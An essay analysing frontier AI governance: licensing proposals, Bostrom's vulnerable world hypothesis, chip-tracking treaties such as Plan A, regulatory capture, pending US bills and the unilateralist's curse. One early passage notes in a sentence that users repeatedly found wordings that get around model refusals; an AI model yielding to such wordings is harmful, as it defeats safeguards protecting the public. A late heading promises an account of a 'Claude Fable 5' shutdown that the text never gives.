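Counting chips can show who is able to train a powerful model, but not whether the model is safe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers what officials should require of the developer. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper bases its case for licensing on three problems.

Developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Its average performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have appeared suddenly. Critics reply that some of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But testers cannot try every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to make it better at solving problems.

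Developers also struggle to make a released model safe. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found wordings that get around the refusals. The same request can also be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it, and the developer often can't see who that is.

Finally, a model can spread beyond the company that developed it. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on condition that they keep the weights private, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. Competitors can also reproduce a model independently. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, while outside researchers took two years to match AlphaFold 2. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that these examples might not be typical and that some of the copying was harmless or useful.

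When a developer releases a model without knowing what it can do, and nobody can retrieve the copies, a fine comes too late. Either problem alone would be easier to handle. Carmakers also discover unexpected faults, but they can recall the cars. If dangerous abilities were predictable, a government could ban those and leave everything else alone. The paper therefore suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. A development licence could require good protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. The paper pointed out that American law already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and requires most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins to register and accept inspections.

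They did not think the models of 2023 justified this. Licensing was only for the highest risks, where weaker rules seemed inadequate, and they warned that rushing it could lock immature standards into law. Regulators without enough expertise might also come to depend on the companies they oversee.

Licensing works better against some of these problems than others. An examiner who tests a model before release can miss the same hidden abilities that its developer missed. A licence can more reliably make the developer guard the weights and release the model in stages, so that people discover its abilities while someone can still withdraw it. Anthropic already does something similar with Mythos 5.2, but no law requires it to.

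### If anyone could build a bomb

Bostrom made an extreme version of the argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

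His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what is forbidden, no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

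Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, and punishment would not deter them. Controlling the ingredients works for real nuclear weapons but wouldn't work if the ingredients were glass and batteries, so the remaining option is to watch everyone. He estimated that if his imagined "freedom tags" cost about $140 per person per year, continuous surveillance of the whole world would cost less than 1% of its GDP. Governments might have to build the system before the danger appeared, because they might get only hours or days of warning.

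Bostrom left open whether any of this would be desirable. He considered the hypothesis unproven, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He also warned that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology that captured it might never have to give up power. The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal. Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

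The paper also supports a milder policy than the total surveillance people often associate with it. Governments can control dangerous AI by watching data centres for as long as it needs a large one, but if it ever runs on a laptop, they will have to watch people instead. Someone who dreads the freedom tag therefore has a reason to use the chokepoints that exist now.

That only helps if society uses the delay well. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability also ends when protection becomes affordable, and he recommended supporting work such as disease monitoring and better air filters. Sastry and colleagues similarly wanted people to use the most powerful computers to develop defences before weaker ones could be used to do harm. Both papers recommend part of Buterin's programme, but they differ from him because they don't assume that protection will exist for every danger or arrive in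 time.

### Defences take longer than models

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling is also about timing. His critics forecast that superintelligence would arrive around 2031, eleven years before the hypothetical outbreak that his defences would stop. Air filters and virus testers would have to reach millions of buildings before they could stop an epidemic, whereas a few companies already control the supply of advanced chips.

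Buterin preferred legal liability, which could fall on users, on developers or on the companies that run models. He also suggested holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Liability could speed up defence without appointing a gatekeeper. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and a court can't award damages after human extinction, so Sastry and colleagues' reason for acting in advance applies here. Liability would still discourage smaller accidents, and insurers might press companies to take care.

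The soft pause was Buterin's fallback. He thought a year of "wartime mode", with everyone working urgently on the danger, could be worth a hundred years of complacency. If so, even a chokepoint that lasted a year or two would be valuable.

The short-timelines argument depends on the forecasts, and it also counts against chokepoints that need international agreement. A government can restrict its own companies within weeks, but an international agreement takes much longer. Bostrom noted that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite fearing nuclear war for decades. Some defences could arrive faster than Buterin's critics assume, especially in software, where AI can find and repair weaknesses. The argument is therefore strongest for controls that one country can impose alone against dangers that need physical defences, and weaker for controls that need a new treaty.

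### Plan A

Some advocates want the treaty anyway. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, the proposal Alexander prefers to Plan C. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises, Kokotajlo believes superintelligence is probably only a few years away and calls the plan the least bad one he knows of.

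Alexander, a minor contributor to Plan A, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would regulate AI jointly, each assuming that the other will cheat if it can. They would first order the few companies that make the chips to supply only licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Nearly all chips would end up in licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

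The two governments would then set a common ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Existing companies would still train the models, and people everywhere could use them. In the mid-2030s AI would stop advancing at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and those systems would spend years on alignment research in heavily guarded data centres. Kokotajlo denies that this means opposing growth. He told Semafor that people must avoid the risks of AI to enjoy the abundance it could bring.

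Plan A resembles the trust minimisation described earlier, because neither government has to believe the other's promises. It protects the United States and China from each other but does little to protect anyone else from them. Other countries would join as observers with less than a real vote.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. At the end of 2025, five leading developers had compute equal to about 6 million H100s, probably less than half the world's total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that total. If China had hidden 1.5% of its share, it would have kept about 9,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster. The hidden amount would be larger by the time of any agreement because the stock is growing. The project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with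 the missing chips.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Some clues are easy to collect. Cloud companies already record how long each customer uses their chips, and a cluster running a model for the public has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on site. Chips could also keep encrypted logs for inspectors to check later. But in 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought existing monitoring methods would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept from one another. Alexander says suitable equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The rest of the plan depends on that estimate, because knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether its owner is obeying the agreement.

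Even a successful deal might not last. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which survived barely two years. Chips and algorithms will also improve until a university's computers can do what now takes a giant data centre, and by then inspectors couldn't catch everyone who cheated. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

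If an agreement to slow AI collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that chips would pile up during the slowdown. After a collapse, a country could put all of them to work on AI research at once, and progress might be far faster than without a deal. People who think that uncontrolled AI is 99% likely to kill everyone have little to lose from this. But if the risk is 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress gradual, the stockpile could cause the sudden leap that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

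Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which the United States and China would each have power over the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. American politicians would find this very hard to accept, but a weaker arrangement would leave more of the danger in place.

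The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants a stricter deal. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while allowing existing, safe applications to continue. In a version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judged that the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also saw no political will for it yet. The full 2025 text admits that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks racing towards superintelligence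 is more dangerous.

### Are chips like uranium?

Advocates of these agreements often compare chips with nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors track uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant and beyond. Sastry and colleagues proposed similarly tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre, with serial numbers and inspections. In their version of the analogy, an AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant.

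The nuclear and chip industries both require expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and both can serve peaceful or dangerous ends. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one company, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nuclear officials also calculate a "breakout time", the shortest period in which a country could produce enough material for a bomb. Plan A similarly estimates that hidden chips would need more than a decade to become decisive.

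The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Inspections and treaties probably deserve part of the credit, but the difficulty of making the material would have kept the number down anyway. North Korea built its weapons despite the controls. The controls also took decades to develop, largely in response to crises, and that is longer than people who expect superintelligence within a few years think we have.

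Chips are harder to detect at borders than uranium because they are not radioactive. A more serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied. Someone who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still has to obtain the material, but someone who steals weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and run the model with far less compute. A single leak could undo years of chip accounting, so a government that controls chips also needs laboratories to keep their weights secret.

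Physics sets a minimum amount of nuclear material for a bomb, but the compute needed to reach any given level of AI ability falls every year, even as the most advanced models need more. If the main danger comes from whoever has the best AI, inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres for as long as extra compute brings an advantage. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a deadly virus, they will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers until monitoring them becomes impossible.

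## Would licensing be captured by the companies it licenses?

An official who licenses AI models has to judge whether a model is safe, and many of the people who know most about its safety are employed by the company that wants the licence. This makes licensing harder than counting chips, which an inspector can do with little help from the companies that own them.

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job, but OpenAI would be happy to recommend people. Critics of licensing suspected that OpenAI, an industry leader, was asking for protection from its competitors through a regulator it could help to staff.

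### How an industry gains from its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and shapes it for its own benefit, because the state can do things no company can, such as keeping out newcomers or holding back a rival product. Part of his evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed for their freight, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, since trucks were little threat to that business.

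Industries win contests over regulation because a few companies share the gains while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors and lets five AI companies each earn an extra $200 million by charging their 100 million customers higher prices. Each customer loses $10, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about the rule, but each company could spend $100 million lobbying for it and still come out $100 million ahead.

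The regulator also needs the industry's knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that much of the expertise on AI comes from the dominant companies. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a licensing bill in December 2026. Three months earlier, he wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A conscientious legislator should do this, but a company that explains the technology well also influences which of its dangers he worries about.

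People also move between government and the laboratories. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later went to work for Anthropic. An agency that refused to hire from the laboratories would struggle to find staff who understood frontier models. But even without a bribe, an examiner who hopes for a much better-paid job at a laboratory has a reason not to make enemies there.

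The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied business influence on ordinary American rule-making, where an agency publishes a draft and anyone can comment. Across over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction that businesses wanted, but they showed no similar response to other commenters. Perhaps the businesses sent better comments, though having money also helps them do that.

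Even a regulator who favours nobody can protect large companies by accident. If complying with a licensing rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million pays 50%. The large company may even profit from the rule. If the rule stops the small company from growing enough to take 1% of the large one's sales, the large company keeps $100 million in revenue for $5 million in compliance costs.

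### An airline board and a drug examiner

From 1938 to 1978, airlines generally needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to run scheduled flights between American states. The Board had to decide whether the public needed the service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the industry and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged about half as much as interstate airlines over similar distances.

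Most of the large airlines fought to keep this system when Congress proposed to end it. The Board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, campaigned successfully for abolition. A captured agency can therefore recover, although this one took forty years to do so.

Drug licensing offers a better precedent. In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back. The company pressed her dozens of times and complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with them, but only 17 in the United States, where the company had already given tablets to doctors as a trial.

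Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide doesn't prove that drug licensing does more good than harm. After thalidomide, Congress also made companies prove that their drugs worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Still, Kelsey resisted heavy pressure from the company, even though it had more expertise than she had behind her.

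I suspect the question each agency had to answer explains much of the difference.

The Board decided whether the market had room for another company, which invites existing companies to object, whereas Kelsey decided whether a product was safe. The Board's mistakes were also harder to notice, because passengers never saw the flights it prevented, while everyone could see the harm thalidomide had done.

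### What would an AI examiner measure?

Licensing AI models would resemble Kelsey's job more than the Board's, but Kelsey could ask for a kind of evidence that scientists broadly agreed on, whereas AI examiners have no equivalent of a clinical trial. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues made this point in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), where they assessed proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that these proposals often don't fit the harms they are meant to prevent, and that some of those harms can be prevented without an AI law. For example, a rule that makes sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers works whether a would-be attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

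Researchers have found that goals often conflict, and that experts disagree about how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. A licensing agency without its own measure will probably adopt one from the companies it licenses.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that people without a licence will build capable models anyway, because the cost of doing so keeps falling. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products ran on the same few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product built on it. They preferred protecting the targets of attacks to licensing models.

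Critics object that licensing would give licensed companies a monopoly and that it wouldn't stop unlicensed developers. These objections are somewhat in tension, because licensing won't create much of a monopoly if unlicensed developers can easily build equivalent models. But a law could still have both problems if it stopped honest start-ups while dishonest or foreign developers carried on.

### What AI companies have lobbied for

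Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences American rules. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

| Channel | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials work on) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding researchers | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
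| Cultural capture, where officials defer to people of high status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers reflect what a small group of informed people had noticed or feared, not how often each method works. The more surprising result is that the experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others, rather than to a licensing scheme that shuts out small competitors.

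The companies' behaviour since 2023 mostly fits that worry. A month after Altman's testimony, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to lighten the AI Act's demands on general-purpose systems. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), he was open to mandatory testing again in the summer of 2026, but said that the "right version matters a lot".

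SB-1047, the vetoed Californian safety bill, split the industry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the bill's sponsors took its feedback into account. Many opponents had called the bill an attempt at capture by the big AI companies. Alexander, who writes the blog, thought they had been proved wrong when three of the biggest companies opposed it.

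That is true of SB-1047, but the bill relied largely on legal liability, which no company wants more of, whereas a licence can be worth having. The amendments also show that companies can decide which parts of a bill survive without writing it. The original bill would have set up a state office for frontier models, and legislators removed it after Anthropic, among others, asked for changes.

Political spending later grew. Leading the Future, a political campaign group founded in 2025, raised over $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Its leaders describe themselves as David fighting a Goliath of non-profits, lobbyists and rival executives. Mowshowitz finds this absurd, and says the group also funded a fake news site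 run by bots. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation.

The clearest example so far is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators and Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, as Hashim (2026) describes it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, outside evaluators would assess the companies, but anyone could certify themselves as an evaluator. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would be required to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of allowing it. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, and many state laws on frontier AI would lose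 their force.

Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, although he liked the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research. He also noted that the government had recently targeted the company. Someone who shares Buterin's fear of gatekeepers might therefore welcome the requirement for a court order, since it stops an official from shutting down a company on her own authority. The self-certified evaluators are harder to defend on those grounds, because they weaken the outside check without protecting anyone from the state. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

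*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that an AI regulator should expect pressure from many other groups. AI might threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. A licensing agency could end up protecting them from AI without making anyone safer.

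### Does sincerity answer the charge?

Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* is the fullest reply to people who think the companies invented the danger. Besides the survey of researchers, it points to people who lost money by speaking out and who would not gain from a rule that protected their old employers. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google to warn people.

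Alexander also noted that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating how to handle superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already worried that companies would race and neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. Alexander added that if the warnings were a corporate plot, it would be an incredibly stupid one. It would certainly be risky, since a company that says its product might kill everyone could get a ban instead of a licence.

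This evidence should settle whether the fear is genuine. It has much less bearing on capture, because Stigler's argument works just as well when everyone is honest. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists' sincerity made the laws easier to pass, and the bootleggers still made money from them.

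One of Alexander's own stories supports the structural argument that a company can contain many sincere people and still lobby for whatever helps it compete. At OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested building a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander wrote that Amodei led a faction that cared about safety, but usually lost to Brockman's faction, which cared about business.

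The structural argument also has a weakness, which is that critics can apply it whichever position a company takes. If the company supports a rule, they can say it wants to shut out competitors, and if it opposes the rule, they can say it wants to stay unregulated. Both are possible forms of capture, but they call for opposite remedies, since a protected monopoly is a reason for lighter rules on small developers and weak rules are a reason for a stronger agency. The record since 2023 gives more support to the fear of weak rules.

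### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
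| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No general approval, but the government can intervene | Official approval | To meet standards that the government sets |

MONITOR is the only full licensing scheme of the three, but Hashim and colleagues point out that it would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. A statute would at least let outsiders see who decides and on what grounds. When companies negotiate privately with officials, they can win favours more easily and have more reason to fear losing them.

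Exemptions decide whether a rule keeps newcomers out. A July 2026 version of FRONTIER, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised, sorted developers by size, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it. Annual audits would apply only to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a verification organisation.

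Under those rules, the company with $10 million in revenue would at most have to submit a report. If the smallest developer required to hire a verifier spent $5 million a year on it, that would be 0.3% of its revenue. So legislators can largely solve the problem of fixed costs if they want to.

The first critic Mowshowitz saw conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but complained that the regulator could move the thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allowed the regulator only to raise them. That protects small developers from an agency that seeks to expand its power. It also means that lobbyists could persuade the agency to exempt more companies, but only Congress could extend the rules to a cheap and dangerous model below the thresholds. The bill also excluded lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, much as Buterin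 would have predicted.

Appeals matter because a frontier model may be out of date within months. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The sponsors of SAFE AI promise "due process" and "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). American companies can normally ask a court to review an agency's final decision, so a developer that failed to get approval under MONITOR could probably sue as well.

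People who think an agency has wrongly approved a model are usually in a weaker position to sue. Each faces only a small share of the danger, and courts generally require a particular injury before they will hear a case. A regulator that expects lawsuits from only one side has a reason to give that side what it wants.

### Who pays the examiner?

FRONTIER and MONITOR both depend on private verifiers. In the July version of FRONTIER, a verifier would need a licence, would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose the licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe. But the developer would still choose and hire the verifier.

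Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Congress could copy this by having the regulator assign and pay the verifiers.

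SAFE AI uses government evaluators to avoid the problem, but evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see things its way. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and quoted one employee who had seen capture set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

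A regulator with too few staff would depend on the industry under any of these designs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists duties that would fall on a single office, including writing the rules, licensing verifiers, reading incident reports and advising on emergency orders. The bill's sponsors offered one safeguard in their *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general would share the power to enforce the law, so a company would have to win over many offices instead of one. Stronger state laws would add another check. None of the three bills would override them, although FRONTIER's July version and Anthropic's draft would have overridden some.

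An agency's incentives can go wrong even without capture. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* describes a hypothetical employee of a new frontier AI agency whose job is to find risky models. If AI were causing attacks on water plants, the FBI and other agencies would step in anyway, but if it weren't, the employee might be tempted to find risks to justify the job. FDA reviewers face a similar pressure, since people blame them much more often for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

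The public has also become better organised than Stigler's theory would suggest. Once a danger frightens enough people, they no longer ignore it as they would a small, scattered cost. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and that independent auditors check the models.

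### Letting the companies choose the yardstick

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped draft the letter.

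Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter in favour of open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Free models help companies that sell chips and cloud computing, because people still need computers to run them. Mowshowitz thought this explained the letter better than its safety arguments. Slower progress at the frontier might similarly suit the companies already there. But OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter, and many of the employees who wanted pacing have shares that could lose value if progress slowed.

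Any agreement on pacing needs a way to measure how capable a model is. At the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

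Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

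Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

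OpenAI's choice of perplexity would affect competitors differently, because a laboratory that relies more on reinforcement learning would have more room under the limit. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the measure to suit itself. But officials mostly know what the companies publish, while each company knows its own models' results in detail. Stigler's followers worry about this dependence on industry knowledge, which in this case arose before any regulator had written a rule.

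The reply also shows how competition can limit capture. Anthropic had the expertise to find faults in a rival's proposal and a commercial reason to look for them, and it published its objections within days. Officials can learn a lot from such disputes, but can't count on them when all the leading companies want the same thing, such as a measure that leaves out models they use only internally.

Congress may soon have to pick a measure anyway. SAFE AI would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which would give CAISI some time to develop its own tests. But the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so the companies will probably have chosen their auditors before Congress decides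 how independent an auditor must be.

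## What a single point of failure costs, and the 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Even an honest, independent examiner will make mistakes, either approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. How often each happens depends partly on her skill and partly on how many other people can make the decision without her.

Suppose ten laboratories have each developed the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten withhold the model is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The other 40% of the time, at least one laboratory releases it, even though all ten meant well.

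Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of N actors errs with probability p, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Each extra actor raises the chance that someone takes a harmful action. In the paper's main model, each actor estimates how good or bad an action would be, and the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the actors' errors, a single actor takes it about 16% of the time, while at least one of four actors takes it about half the time. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, who brought one or two dozen European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their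 descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Careful actors can reduce the danger without talking to each other. Each can consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of 0.54 standard deviations, and four should each require one full standard deviation. But they need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a laboratory often doesn't know who else has a similar AI model.

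Appointing one gatekeeper also removes the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person in the group may decide. This cuts the chance of a wrong release from 40% to 5%, but everyone now depends on that person's judgement. If she wrongly blocks a safe model, nobody gets it. If any of the ten laboratories could release the model, it would stay blocked only if all ten made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion.

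The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one actor can block something, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Each additional actor with a veto makes a mistaken veto more likely. If a safe model needs the approval of ten regulators, and each independently makes the mistake of refusing 5% of the time, at least one will block it about 40% of the time.

| Who can release a model | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a safe model stays blocked |
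|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 40% | Almost zero |
| One gatekeeper | 5% | 5% |
| All ten together | Almost zero | 40% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The percentages don't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose ten laboratories can each release any of 100 new models, one of which is dangerous. A single gatekeeper would wrongly block about five of the safe models but cut the chance of a dangerous release by 35 percentage points. That is a good trade if a dangerous release does more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Someone worried about engineered plagues would accept it immediately, but someone worried about slightly better phishing emails probably wouldn't.

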